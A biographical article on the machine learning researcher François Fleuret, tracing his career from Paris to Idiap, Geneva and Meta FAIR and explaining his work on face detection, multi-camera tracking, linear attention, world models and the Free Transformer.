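# François Fleuret: a professional biography

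## Career from Paris to Geneva and Meta

François Fleuret (born 1972) is a French and Swiss machine learning researcher. He is a full professor at the University of Geneva, where he holds the chair of machine learning, and has also been a research scientist at Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory since November 2024. He trained as a mathematician in Paris and has spent most of his working life in French-speaking Switzerland, including nearly thirteen years as head of a research group in Martigny. He also co-founded Neural Concept, which sells machine learning tools for engineering design, and wrote *The Little Book of Deep Learning*.

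Machine learning means building programs whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by hand. The program contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure changes until the program does what its builders want. In *Le règne de l'IA*, a feature by Monnet and Vos for the University of Geneva's magazine *Campus*, Fleuret explains this with 10,000 chest X-rays from patients who have covid and 10,000 from patients who don't. The parameters start out random, so the first diagnoses are useless. Training is a very large calculation that looks for parameter values with which the program diagnoses all 20,000 images correctly. If training goes well, the program also correctly diagnoses a new image that was not used in training.

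Much of Fleuret's research has been about how much computation and data machine-learning methods need. In a biography from October 2025, he gives his main focus as "computational aspects and sample efficiency". Sample efficiency refers to how little data or experience a method needs to reach a given performance.

### Paris, Chicago and Lausanne

The earliest degrees on Fleuret's CV are two master's-level degrees from 1995. He received a *Diplôme d'Études Approfondies* in probability, a French research degree that came before the doctorate, from the University of Paris VI. He also received a *magistère* in mathematics and computer science from Paris VI and the École Normale Supérieure, a small, highly selective school in Paris. In 2000 he earned his doctorate in mathematics from Paris VI and INRIA, France's national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics. His thesis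 was on finding faces in images, and the jury gave its congratulations along with the grade. Donald Geman, a mathematician who works on the statistics of images, supervised the doctorate, and the two published together from 1999 to 2011.

Fleuret was a postdoctoral researcher in the computer science department of the University of Chicago from September 2000 to June 2001, and then spent three months in a computational neuroscience group at EPFL, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. In October 2001 he returned to INRIA as a *chargé de recherche*, the junior grade of its permanent research staff, and stayed until the end of 2003. His papers from those years are partly about searching collections of images and video by their content.

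In January 2004 he returned to EPFL, joining its computer vision laboratory, CVLab, as a senior researcher. Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. There he began working with Pascal Fua, and they continued to publish together long after he left the job, with joint papers dating from 2005 to 2018. In 2006, while in Lausanne, he received his habilitation in mathematics from the University of Paris XIII for a dissertation on generative models and algorithmic efficiency. The habilitation is a French degree above the doctorate that qualifies its holder to supervise doctoral students. The University of Geneva's staff page, *François Fleuret*, gives the same years for his doctorate and habilitation.

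Fleuret left EPFL's CVLab in July 2007. The career summary that Monnet and Vos printed beside their interview omits the next thirteen years, the longest stretch of his career. It goes straight from EPFL in 2004 to an EPFL professorial title in 2019 and the Geneva chair in 2020, so a reader could easily conclude that he had been in Lausanne all along.

### Idiap and the EPFL titles

In August 2007, Fleuret joined the Idiap Research Institute, an independent, non-profit foundation for artificial intelligence research in Martigny, in the canton of Valais. Its founders in 1991 included the town, the canton, EPFL and the University of Geneva. Idiap's *François Fleuret was named as Adjunct Professor* also gives August 2007 as his start date. He led the Machine Learning group until June 2020, as Idiap confirmed when he left.

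The doctoral students Fleuret supervised at Idiap took their degrees at EPFL, since Idiap is not a university. Agreements between the two institutions allowed this. They have had a joint development plan since 2008, according to Idiap's federal funding announcement, *2013-2016*, and Idiap became an affiliate of EPFL's doctoral programme in electrical engineering. Several Idiap scientists hold academic positions and teach at EPFL, as Idiap (2025) noted when the two renewed their alliance.

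An EPFL academic title is separate from a job at EPFL, and the directive that defines these titles does not cover job function or terms of employment (EPFL, 2019). Fleuret held two of them while Idiap employed him. From March 2011 to August 2019 he was a *maître d'enseignement et de recherche*, which he translates as "adjunct faculty" and EPFL as "senior scientist". From September 2019 he was an adjunct professor in the School of Engineering.

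The first title probably allowed Fleuret to direct doctoral theses without a professor beside him. EPFL's current rules (2026) require every doctoral candidate to have a primary thesis director who is either an EPFL professor or a senior scientist with the right to supervise theses, and a similar rule may have applied in 2011. The dates on his CV fit this explanation. He supervised the four doctorates completed up to 2012 jointly with Fua, and the first two he supervised alone, those of Charles Dubout and Nicolae Suditu, were completed in 2013.

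The second title recognised Fleuret's work and tied him more closely to EPFL, but it was not a chair there, and he went on running his group in Martigny. In September 2019 the ETH Board, which governs the two federal institutes, appointed 25 professors. According to its *25 Professorinnen und Professoren an den beiden ETH ernannt* (2019), Fleuret was one of five further people who received the title of professor. Two of the others, Jocelyne Bloch and Jacques Duparc, were already professors at the University of Lausanne. Idiap reported the news as though Fleuret were one of the 25. EPFL (2019) probably added to the confusion by listing all its names as appointments, though its entry for Fleuret describes him as a member of Idiap.

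### Running the Machine Learning group

In 2019, Idiap described the group as focusing particularly on computational efficiency, with applications ranging from spotting manufacturing defects to tracking people and biological structures. Leading it included raising money, and Fleuret's CV lists more than thirty grants and industrial contracts going back to 2005. They funded varied work, including a project on optimising coffee machines (67,000 francs). The Swiss National Science Foundation paid 375,000 francs for work on choosing which examples to train on (2017–2020), and a Swiss innovation agency paid 366,000 francs for a project with the company E.S. Concept on digitally replacing the contents of perimeter boards in real time (2015–2016).

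The biggest project he coordinated was MASH, short for "Massive Sets of Heuristics for Machine Learning", which the European Union funded through its Seventh Framework Programme. The budget was 2.5 million francs, of which Fleuret managed 650,000. According to Idiap's *MASH* project page, the project ran from January 2010 to June 2013, and its partners were the French research organisations CNRS and INRIA, the Czech Technical University, the Weierstrass Institute in Berlin and the University of Potsdam.

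Learning programs at that time rarely worked on raw pixels. Researchers first wrote small routines that turned an image into more useful numbers, such as a measure of how many edges it contained, and the program learned from those numbers. The MASH project called these routines heuristics, which it defined broadly as any algorithms that process raw inputs to produce values relevant to the problem. The project expected that good performance would take hundreds of them, more than one team could sensibly write. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the plan was therefore to have many people build them together, as volunteers do with open-source software or an online encyclopedia. The heuristics could then make up for one another's weaknesses, since they drew on different sources of information.

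In *The MASH project*, slides for a 2010 talk in Berlin, Fleuret described how an outside contributor would take part. The contributor would write a heuristic with a software kit and upload it to a repository that kept every version and recorded which heuristic descended from which. In private experiments, the contributor could test it with a limited number of other heuristics on reduced settings. The consortium would define the public experiments, which would combine many heuristics on full-scale data. The final tests would be to control a character in a realistic 3D simulator and a real robot arm.

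In the interview with Monnet and Vos, Fleuret dates the field's turning point to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto used deep learning to cut the error rate on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, from about 25% to 15%. Deep learning uses large neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple calculations, with parameters throughout. Such a network learns during training to compute useful numbers from the raw image. Unluckily for MASH, which was still running, this removed most of the reason for asking hundreds of people to devise them.

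The group kept working on the idea for a time. The Hasler Foundation, a Swiss funder of computing research, paid 293,000 francs for a sequel from 2013 to 2017. Idiap's *Massive Sets of Heuristics for Machine Learning II* presents it partly as a chance to pursue questions unforeseen in the original proposal, such as how a program that learns by imitation can split a long behaviour into reusable chunks. But by 2016 Fleuret was organising a three-day workshop on deep learning at Idiap for about 250 people, and in 2017 he obtained 120,000 francs from the Loterie Romande, the lottery of French-speaking Switzerland, for a cluster of graphics processors to run neural networks.

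Doctoral supervision was the other large part of the job. His CV, in a version whose newest entries date from 2024, lists 21 completed doctorates, 13 of them jointly under EPFL and Idiap, and nine more in progress. He supervised seven of the 21 with Fua, including those of Jérôme Berclaz (2010) and Pierre Baqué (2018). Angelos Katharopoulos, who finished in 2022, and Arnaud Pannatier, who was still working on his thesis in 2024, belonged to the Idiap group. Fleuret supervised Matteo Pagliardini, a student at EPFL, with Martin Jaggi, a professor there and Fleuret's co-author on papers from 2020 to 2024.

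Fleuret was also an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading computer vision journal, from 2012 to 2022. Conferences matter as much as journals in machine learning, and he was an area chair for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, seven times between 2012 and 2020. Area chairs oversee the review of a batch of papers and recommend which to accept. He held the same role for ICML, AAAI and the computer vision conference ICCV. He sat on the committee of EPFL's electrical engineering doctoral programme from 2015 to 2020, and served as an expert for research funding bodies in Switzerland and five other European countries.

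### Geneva and Meta

In July 2020 Fleuret became a full professor in the computer science department of the University of Geneva, where he set up a Machine Learning group. Idiap, in Martigny, made him its first External Research Fellow so that he could keep working with his former colleagues there. He dates the fellowship from May 2021. He also kept his EPFL title.

The Geneva group started with a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation for machine learning in particle physics and the study of solar flares (2020–2024). Fleuret's share was 650,000 of the 2.6 million francs, and three of the six Geneva doctoral students on his CV worked in that area. Two of the others, Vincent Micheli and Eloi Alonso, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

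In November 2024, Fleuret joined the Core Learning and Reasoning team at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. FAIR dates from 2013, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, joined what was then Facebook as the laboratory's founding director (Fortune, 2025).

Fleuret kept his Geneva professorship when he joined Meta, although some profile sites give the impression that he left the university. The Org's *François Fleuret*, for example, lists him at Meta and puts the professorship "prior to this". His CV lists a joint position from November 2024, as research scientist at FAIR and full professor at Geneva. Monnet and Vos, writing for the university, report that he stayed on part-time. His biography of October 2025 still lists him as head of the Geneva group and holder of the chair, and in September 2026 his home page listed Meta FAIR, the University of Geneva and Neural Concept,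 in that order. He also has a Swiss National Science Foundation grant of 746,000 francs, running from 2024 to 2027, for research on attention, an operation central to current language models. It is the largest sum under his direct management on his CV.

Fleuret gave up his two honorary positions with earlier employers when he joined Meta in November 2024. In October he still described himself as an adjunct professor at EPFL and an External Research Fellow at Idiap.

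## Detecting faces and tracking people: the work with Donald Geman and Pascal Fua

Fleuret worked with Geman on recognising objects in single images, and with Fua mainly on following people through video from several cameras. Both problems involve searching through far more possibilities than a computer can check one by one. In his habilitation summary, *Modèles Génératifs et Efficacité Algorithmique pour la Prédiction*, Fleuret (2006) argues that naive techniques would solve most real problems almost optimally if computing power were infinite. Because it is limited, he took the amount of computation into account when designing his methods.

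### Coarse-to-fine face detection

In his thesis, *Détection hiérarchique de visages par apprentissage statistique* (2000), Fleuret set out to find every frontal face in a single greyscale photograph, without using colour, movement or depth. A face can have any pose (position, size and orientation in the image). Expressions, glasses and hair also change how it looks, and shadows can create false edges or hide real ones. The usual method was to train a classifier to label a small patch of the image as face or background, then run it at every position and at several sizes. Almost every patch is background, so this method spends almost all its computing time on patches without a face.

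According to Fleuret, a neural network face detector by Henry Rowley and colleagues took 140 seconds per image on a machine comparable to a powerful PC. A quick first pass cut this to two seconds but reduced the share of faces found from 85.3% to 74%. Many uses needed even faster detection. *Coarse-to-Fine Object Detection* (Fleuret and Sahbi, 2003) mentions television archives with hundreds of thousands of hours of video, and real-time detection, which means processing several images per second.

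Fleuret's solution, published with Geman in 2001 as *Coarse-to-fine Face Detection*, was to start with fast tests that each cover many poses. Slower tests for particular poses run only where the fast ones succeed. The work was part of a wider project that treated image recognition as a game of twenty questions.

The detector in the thesis works on a patch of 64 × 64 pixels. It covers faces whose midpoint between the eyes lies in a central square of 8 × 8 pixels, with the eyes 10 to 20 pixels apart and the head tilted by up to 20 degrees either way. The program moves the patch across the image in steps of eight pixels, then shrinks the image and repeats this to find larger faces. Fleuret halved this set of poses six times, first by position, then by tilt and finally by size. This gives 64 small sets of poses, or 127 sets counting the larger ones, and he called all of these sets cells. Each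 cell has its own test, but the program only had to learn 11 of them, because a test for one position also works for another once its coordinates are shifted.

The tests check for edges, where the image changes sharply between light and dark. An elementary test succeeds if an edge of a given type appears in a short strip of pixels around a given point. Training picks the shortest strip, up to a limit of seven pixels, with which the test succeeds on at least half of the training faces. Making the whole image brighter or raising its contrast doesn't affect the result, because the edge detector only compares differences in brightness.

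Single edges turn up on walls and trees as well as on faces. Fleuret therefore combined elementary tests into arrangements, which are present only if all their tests succeed. An arrangement of eight edges is rare on background, but it is useful only if it is still fairly common on faces. The program finds such arrangements by measuring correlation. If U and V are two tests, each equal to 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, their correlation is

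$$\rho(U,V)=\frac{P(U=1,V=1)-P(U=1)\,P(V=1)}{\sqrt{P(U=1)\,P(U=0)\,P(V=1)\,P(V=0)}}$$

where P is the probability over faces with poses in the cell. The correlation is zero if the tests are independent and positive if they tend to succeed together. Two edges on the same eyebrow have a positive correlation because the eyebrow moves as one piece. The program keeps pairs of tests with a correlation of at least 0.1. It then treats each pair as a single test and joins pairs into fours by the same rule, and so on up to larger sizes.

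Even a threshold of 0.1 makes a large difference. Suppose eight elementary tests each succeed on half of all faces. If they were independent, all eight would succeed together on 1 face in 256. With a correlation of exactly 0.1 at every joining step, the figure is about 1 in 56. The arrangements that Fleuret's program learned appeared on faces much more often than his theoretical minimum.

The program counts how many arrangements of each size are present in the patch, starting with the smallest, and rejects the patch as soon as a count falls below a minimum. Training sets these minimums low enough to accept practically every face, so a face with one eyebrow hidden can still pass even though some arrangements are missing.

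Fleuret trained the system on only 300 photographs, on which he marked the eyes and mouth by hand. The program rotated, resized and shifted them to make 1,200 training images for each test it learned. The systems he compared his own with used between 4,150 and 50,000 examples. He attributed the difference to estimating each correlation separately. A neural network adjusts many linked parameters at once, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in a small training set. When he checked the arrangements on faces kept out of training, 80% still met the 0.1 threshold, which suggests that most of them were real regularities.

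### What the search saves and what it gives up

A patch counts as a face only if at least one of the smallest cells passes its test and every larger cell containing it passes too. The program starts with the test for the whole set of poses and drops the patch if that fails. If it succeeds, the program tests one half of the poses and continues into smaller cells as long as the tests succeed. When one fails, it goes back and tries the other half.

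The saving is easiest to see with invented numbers. Take 1,000 background patches and eight small cells, so that the cells come in four sizes. Suppose that every test costs the same, wrongly accepts one patch in ten, and makes its errors independently of the others. Running all eight of the smallest cells' tests on every patch takes 8,000 tests and gives about 800 false alarms. Working from coarse to fine goes like this:

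| Size of cell | Tests run | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| All eight poses | 1,000 | 100 |
| Four poses | 200 | 20 |
| Two poses | 40 | 4 |
| One pose | 8 | about 1 |

The total is 1,248 tests and about one false alarm.

Real tests are less independent than this. In an example from the thesis, the number of alarms fell from 1,920 at depth zero to 242 at depth one, but only from 57 to 42 at the last step, so the coarse tests removed most of them. Fleuret proved that the strategy requiring the least computation must begin with the coarsest test, assuming that errors are independent and that the computation a test needs rises ever more steeply with its power to reject background. He did not fully prove that the rest of his search order was the best, but a computer check of a small case with four poses supported it.

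On a 450 MHz Pentium II, the program processed a 450 × 350 pixel image in 0.68 seconds. Finding edges and computing the elementary tests took 0.56 seconds, and the search took 0.12. The program missed 5.4% of the faces in Fleuret's test scenes and gave about 0.5 false alarms per 100 × 100 pixel square, or roughly eight for an image of this size.

Fleuret accepted eight false alarms, far too many for a finished detector, because he meant the program as a first stage that would pick out a few places for a slower program to check. Heavily textured areas caused particular trouble because the tests only counted edges that were present, so extra edges could never make a patch fail. The method also worked only on faces seen from the front.

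In *Fast Face Detection with Precise Pose Estimation* (2002), Fleuret and Geman addressed the texture problem by also counting places where a face should be flat. They kept the pose cells and the chain of tests from the thesis, but dropped its most elaborate part, the learning of arrangements, and went back to counting single edges. They reasoned that edges become less correlated as the pose becomes more tightly constrained, so looking for combinations adds little in the smallest cells. The new version found 92% of the faces in pictures from news websites. It still had trouble with blurred images, and Fleuret and Geman considered their training database too small and biased.

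In the 2000s, the standard face detector became the one Viola and Jones described in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004). It used a cascade of 38 classifiers, most of them slightly more complex than the one before, and dropped a patch as soon as one classifier rejected it. Viola and Jones described this structure as related to Fleuret and Geman's work, but their cascade didn't divide faces by pose. It also computed features much faster, by first building a table of running sums over the image from which it could compute any feature at any size in a few operations. Fleuret's program had spent most of its time computing features. Viola and Jones's detector processed 15 images per second, taking about a tenth of the time Fleuret's program had needed per image, although their images were smaller and their processor was faster.

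Deep networks later replaced both approaches. They learn their own features and are much better at detecting faces that are in profile, blurred or partly hidden, but they need far more training examples. WIDER FACE, a collection from 2016 that became standard for training and testing face detectors, has nearly 400,000 labelled faces. The coarse-to-fine idea remained in use after the edge tests were dropped. MTCNN, a popular detector from the same year, runs a small network over the whole image and passes the patches it doesn't reject to two larger networks.

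### Cats and abstract shapes

Dividing poses into cells requires training examples for each cell. For faces, Fleuret could make them by rotating and resizing photographs, but no similar operation turns a picture of a curled-up cat into one of a cat stretching. *Stationary Features and Cat Detection* (Fleuret and Geman, 2008) examined how the number of examples and the fineness of the pose division affect accuracy and computation. For objects that vary a lot, splitting up the training data severely reduced accuracy, and checking every fine pose took too much computation.

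*Stationary Features and Cat Detection* addressed this problem with pose-indexed features, measurements that depend on both the image and a proposed pose. Such a feature might check for an edge just above the proposed position of the cat's head, wherever that is. If the features are stationary, meaning that their statistics are the same for every pose, one classifier can learn from all the examples together. In a 2007 talk, Geman described this as folding the hierarchy for training and unfolding it for the search. The abstract is in MERLOT, a catalogue of educational material, under the title *Stationary Features and Folded Hierarchies for Efficient Object Detection*.

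In 2011, Fleuret, Geman and four colleagues compared people and machine-learning programs in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, published in PNAS. The test has 23 problems. In each one, pictures of random outlines fall into two categories according to a hidden rule, such as whether two shapes are identical or whether one shape lies inside another. People saw the pictures one at a time, guessed each one's category and learned the right answer. The programs trained on labelled pictures using standard methods of the time.

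People usually worked out the rule from a handful of examples. The programs' error rates varied widely between problems and were still far higher than people's after thousands of examples. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since people had a lifetime of experience with shapes, while the programs learned only from the training pictures. But it showed how poorly the methods of 2011 handled relations between shapes.

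Deep networks have since closed much of the gap in accuracy with people. Early networks did well on problems about where shapes are, but had trouble judging whether two shapes were the same. In 2021, Nicola Messina and colleagues reported that newer networks beat human accuracy on three of four difficult same-or-different problems. The networks still needed far more examples than a person does.

### Following people with several cameras

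In a busy room, people often walk behind one another and disappear from a camera's view. A camera at a different angle may still show them, so the difficulty is combining the views. In *Multi-Camera People Tracking with a Probabilistic Occupancy Map* (2008), Fleuret, Jérôme Berclaz, Richard Lengagne and Fua did this with a map of the floor.

Fleuret had already explained the model in his habilitation summary. The program divides the floor into positions about 20 cm apart, each either occupied or empty. A square room six metres across has about 900 such positions. At each moment, the program takes one image from each of the synchronised cameras and reduces it to black and white, separating the moving parts from the still background.

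The program can calculate where a person standing at any position would appear in each view, because the position and angle of every camera are known. It draws that person as a plain rectangle 175 cm tall and 30 cm wide. For any guess about which positions are occupied, it can therefore draw the picture that each camera ought to give and compare it with the real one. If B is the real black-and-white image and A is the drawn one, the probability of B is proportional to

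$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B-A\rVert_1}{\sigma\,\lVert A\rVert_1}\right)$$

The numerator is the number of pixels that differ, and ‖A‖₁ is the number that the rectangles cover. The constant σ sets how much mismatch the model allows. The program multiplies the results for all the cameras, so a good guess has to fit every view.

The program can't try every guess, because 900 positions allow 2⁹⁰⁰ combinations. Instead, it gives each position its own probability of being occupied. It treats the positions as independent and adjusts the 900 probabilities to approximate the full answer as closely as possible. In each round, it compares how well the drawn pictures would match with and without a person at each position, given the current probabilities everywhere else. If adding a person improves the match, it raises the probability for that position.

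The method detects hidden people by combining views from several cameras. If one camera shows a single silhouette, it could come from one person or from two people standing in line. Adding a second person behind the first hardly changes the drawing for that camera, so its image is consistent with both possibilities. But if a camera at the side shows two silhouettes, only a guess with two people fits both views.

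The map gives people's positions at one instant but doesn't link them over time. To do that, the 2008 system processed many frames together using dynamic programming, which finds the best long path by extending the best shorter ones. A good path passes through positions that are likely to be occupied, requires a plausible speed and matches the person's appearance. With two to four cameras at eye level, the system accurately followed up to six people over thousands of frames, even though the lighting changed and people often blocked one another from view.

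It computed these paths one person at a time, so a path found early could take positions that belonged to someone else. To reduce this risk, it started with the people who were easiest to follow. Berclaz, Fleuret, Engin Türetken and Fua found a better solution in *Multiple Object Tracking using K-Shortest Paths Optimization* (2011). They treated people as a flow through a network of floor positions at successive times, with room for at most one person at each point. A fast algorithm could then find the best set of paths for everyone together. If the detector missed someone in one frame but found them before and after, their path still continued through that frame.

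This version relied on position alone, so it could swap the paths of two people who met. Horesh Ben Shitrit, whom Fleuret and Fua supervised, worked with them and Berclaz on an extension that used appearance to keep people's identities separate. Fleuret also lists a project from 2011 to 2013 on tracking and identifying players in team sports, and a European patent on tracking several people with network flows.

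Crowds were still difficult, because black-and-white silhouettes merge when people stand close together. Deep networks can recognise people from the original images, but training them to combine several views requires footage with each person's position marked. Tatjana Chavdarova, one of Fleuret's doctoral students at Idiap, worked with him, Fua and others on the WILDTRACK dataset, released in 2018. Seven synchronised cameras with overlapping views filmed pedestrians outside the main building of ETH Zurich, and annotators marked the positions of about 300 people over 400 frames. WILDTRACK is now a standard test for detecting pedestrians with several cameras.

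## Cheaper learning, attention and world models: research at Idiap, Geneva and Meta

Fleuret's face detector saved computation by skipping most of the image. Once deep networks had become standard, much of the computation went into training them, and he looked for ways to reduce it. He and Angelos Katharopoulos noted in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) that most training examples teach a network little after the first few passes through the data. In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), they used little computation to estimate how strongly each example would change the network's parameters, and trained more often on the examples with the largest effect.

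### Attention with a fixed-size memory

Katharopoulos and Fleuret then turned to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer handles a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three further lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of one token with the key of another to get a weight, and then uses these weights to average the values. For token number i, the result is

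$$y_i=\frac{\sum_j w(q_i,k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_j w(q_i,k_j)}$$

Standard attention computes the weight $w(q,k)=\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{D})$, where D is the number of entries in a query, then divides each weight by the sum of the weights so that they add up to one. Together, these steps are called softmax. Each of the N tokens has a weight for every token in the text, so there are N² weights, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the work.

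Recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before transformers, don't have this problem. They read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory of fixed size from each step to the next, so each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But they are slow to train because the steps must be computed in order, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

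Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, combined the two advantages by changing the weight. They replaced the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function that transforms each query and each key separately. The query is then a common factor in both sums, and they could take it outside:

$$y_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)^{T}\sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^{T}}{\phi(q_i)^{T}\sum_j \phi(k_j)}$$

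Neither sum now contains the query, so the program can compute both once and use them for every token, much as a(b + c) takes one multiplication where ab + ac takes two. Reproducing softmax exactly would require a φ with infinitely many entries. The group instead chose a simple φ that turns each entry x into x + 1 if x is positive and eˣ otherwise, which keeps all the weights positive.

Suppose that queries, keys and values have 64 entries each. Standard attention needs 64 multiplications to compare a query with a key and 64 more to weight the value, or 128 for each pair of tokens. The new version needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 multiplications to add a token to the first sum and another 4,096 to read the result, or 8,192 for each token. (Both counts leave out some minor operations.) For 50 tokens, the new version needs more multiplications than standard attention, 409,600 against 320,000. For 50,000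 tokens, it needs nearly 800 times fewer, about 410 million against 320 billion.

When a model generates text, each token can use only the tokens before it. The sums then grow by one term at each step:

$$S_i=S_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)\,v_i^{T},\qquad z_i=z_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)$$

After updating S and z, the program can discard the key and value. In the example it keeps 4,160 numbers, whether it has read ten tokens or a million. The model is a recurrent network, hence the paper's title, but it can still process all the tokens in parallel during training.

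The 2020 experiments were on images and speech. For handwritten digits, which the models drew pixel by pixel, linear attention (as the method is now known) produced 142.8 images per second, compared with 0.45 for standard attention. Its quality was slightly worse, at 0.644 bits per dimension against 0.621 (lower is better). On small colour photographs, with sequences about four times as long, it was more than 4,000 times faster. It also scored slightly better, 3.40 against 3.47, but each model had trained for one week, and linear attention completed three times as many passes over the data in that time. In speech recognition, linear attention trained more than three times faster but was clearly less accurate, getting 8.08% of the speech sounds wrong, compared with 5.12% for standard attention.

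The figure of 4,000 exaggerates what a language model would gain. The standard transformer in that comparison recomputed the keys and values of all earlier pixels for every new pixel, whereas language models normally store them. Linear attention also needed so little memory that it could generate many images at once, up to 10,000 for the digits, and the speeds count every image in the batch.

Few large language models rely on linear attention alone, because its fixed-size memory limits how much detail it can keep. For the text of 50,000 tokens, standard attention would store 6.4 million numbers and linear attention only 4,160. Several models of 2025 therefore mixed the two. MiniMax-01 used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear used it in three of every four. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use newer versions of linear attention that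 can fade or replace old contents of the memory, whereas the 2020 version could only add to it. Alibaba kept the mixture for Qwen3.5 in 2026, but MiniMax had returned to standard attention for its M2 model in late 2025, after finding that the mixed design did worse on complicated reasoning. Research on this trade-off continues. *Free Energy Mixer*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a better way of reading stored values, but the computation still grows with N² for softmax attention and with N for linear attention.

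Fleuret's work with Martin Jaggi at EPFL also aimed to improve transformers' performance at a given size. In *DenseFormer* (2024), they and their students Matteo Pagliardini and Amirkeivan Mohtashami gave each layer a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier layers, instead of the usual output of the previous layer alone. This adds at most a few thousand parameters, even to a very large model, and the resulting models predicted text as well as much deeper standard transformers.

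### Learning Atari games inside a simulation

In Geneva, Fleuret and his doctoral students Vincent Micheli and Eloi Alonso worked on sample efficiency in reinforcement learning. Programs that learn Atari video games by trial and error usually practise for 50 million steps per game. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 100,000 actions per game, roughly two hours of play, across 26 games.

One way to manage with so little experience is to learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and practise inside it. The program, or agent, first plays the real game and records the images, its actions and the rewards. The world model trains on these recordings. The agent then practises in the simulated game, which uses none of its 100,000 actions. It returns to the real game to collect more recordings, and the cycle repeats. The method's weakness is that the agent also learns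 the simulation's errors.

In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret built the simulation from a transformer. Their system, IRIS, converts each image into 16 tokens from a learned vocabulary, so a game becomes a sequence of image tokens and actions, like text. The transformer continues the sequence one token at a time and predicts the reward and whether the game is over. A second network converts the tokens back into an image for the agent.

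The benchmark's usual measure is the human-normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random play}}{\text{human score}-\text{random play}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play gives 0 and human play gives 1. IRIS averaged 1.046 and beat the human score in 10 of the 26 games. A few games inflate the average. IRIS scored about 5.8 in Boxing but 0.03 in Alien, and its median was below 0.3. Its average was the best for a method that doesn't search ahead through moves before acting. EfficientZero, which does search ahead and needs much more computation as a result, had already averaged 1.943.

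Sixteen tokens can't hold every detail of an image, and in games a few pixels can matter a great deal. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy could turn into a reward for one frame, which makes it hard to learn what to avoid. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) therefore did without tokens in *Diffusion for World Modeling*. Their system, DIAMOND, generates each frame by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the preceding frames and the agent's actions. Fleuret supervised the project jointly with Tim Pearce of Microsoft Research.

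Image generators often take dozens or hundreds of such steps, which would be far too slow for a simulation that has to produce millions of frames. DIAMOND takes three, fewer than the 16 predictions per frame that IRIS needs, and it trained faster than IRIS. One step was enough for Breakout, where the ball moves predictably. In Boxing, where the opponent could move in several ways, a single step gave a blurred average of the possibilities, and extra steps made the picture settle on one of them.

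DIAMOND averaged 1.459 and beat the human score in 11 games, the best result at the time for an agent trained entirely inside a world model. It did especially well in games where small details matter, scoring 3,699 points in Asterix against 854 for IRIS. But it scored well below IRIS in some games, including Battle Zone (4,702 against 13,074) and Demon Attack (288 against 2,034).

Alonso and colleagues also used the method as a game engine, training a larger version on 87 hours of recorded play from *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a 3D shooting game. Training took 12 days on a single graphics card. People could walk around the simulated map with a keyboard and mouse at ten frames per second. The model had access to only a few recent frames, so a different part of the map could appear after a player walked up to a wall. Players could also jump again in mid-air, because the recordings contained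 too few such attempts for the model to learn that they fail.

Other methods have overtaken both systems. EfficientZero and BBF, a method that uses no simulation, already scored higher on the benchmark when DIAMOND came out, and EfficientZero V2 raised the average to about 2.4 in 2024. Among agents that learn inside a world model, TWISTER, by Maxime Burchi and Radu Timofte, reached 1.62 in 2025. For playable simulations, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) creates new 3D worlds from a written description and keeps them consistent for several minutes.

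### Neural Concept

Fleuret had already worked at EPFL on replacing an engineering simulator with a network. To make a car or an aircraft wing more aerodynamic, engineers run slow simulations of the airflow around each candidate shape, so they can try only a few. In *Geodesic Convolutional Shape Optimization* (2018), Pierre Baqué, Edoardo Remelli, Fleuret and Pascal Fua trained a network to imitate the simulator. The network is faster, and engineers can also use it to calculate how each small change of shape would affect the result, and so improve the shape step by step. The optimised shapes were 5 to 20% better than those from earlier methods on standard problems. Fleuret co-founded Neural Concept the same year to develop such tools commercially. He has been on its board since then, and chaired it until 2021. In December 2025 the company raised $100 million in a round led by Goldman Sachs.

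### The Free Transformer

At Meta, Fleuret was one of several dozen contributors to the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters described in *CWM* (2025). Its training data included recordings of running programs, which show how each line of code changes the program's variables.

Fleuret developed the Free Transformer alone. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) starts from the fact that an ordinary language model makes random choices only when it picks tokens. A model trained on positive and negative film reviews, for example, has no separate step for choosing which kind to write. It picks one word at a time, and at each point it has to work out from the words so far which kind it is writing.

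For example, suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that each word matches the review's overall opinion nine times in ten. If the model chooses a positive opinion before it starts writing, the next word is positive with probability 0.9, whatever came before. Otherwise, it has to estimate the opinion from the words so far. After two positive words and one negative word, the review is positive with probability 0.9, so the next word is positive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The model has to update this calculation after every word, and a few badly chosen words can send the text off course. A large transformer can learn to do this, but Fleuret argued that doing so uses up capacity and may fail on unfamiliar material.

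The Free Transformer therefore receives random numbers, which it can use to set such properties. Halfway through its layers, the model adds a random value Z for each token, drawn from 65,536 equally likely possibilities. The values have no preset meaning, and the model learns to use them during training.

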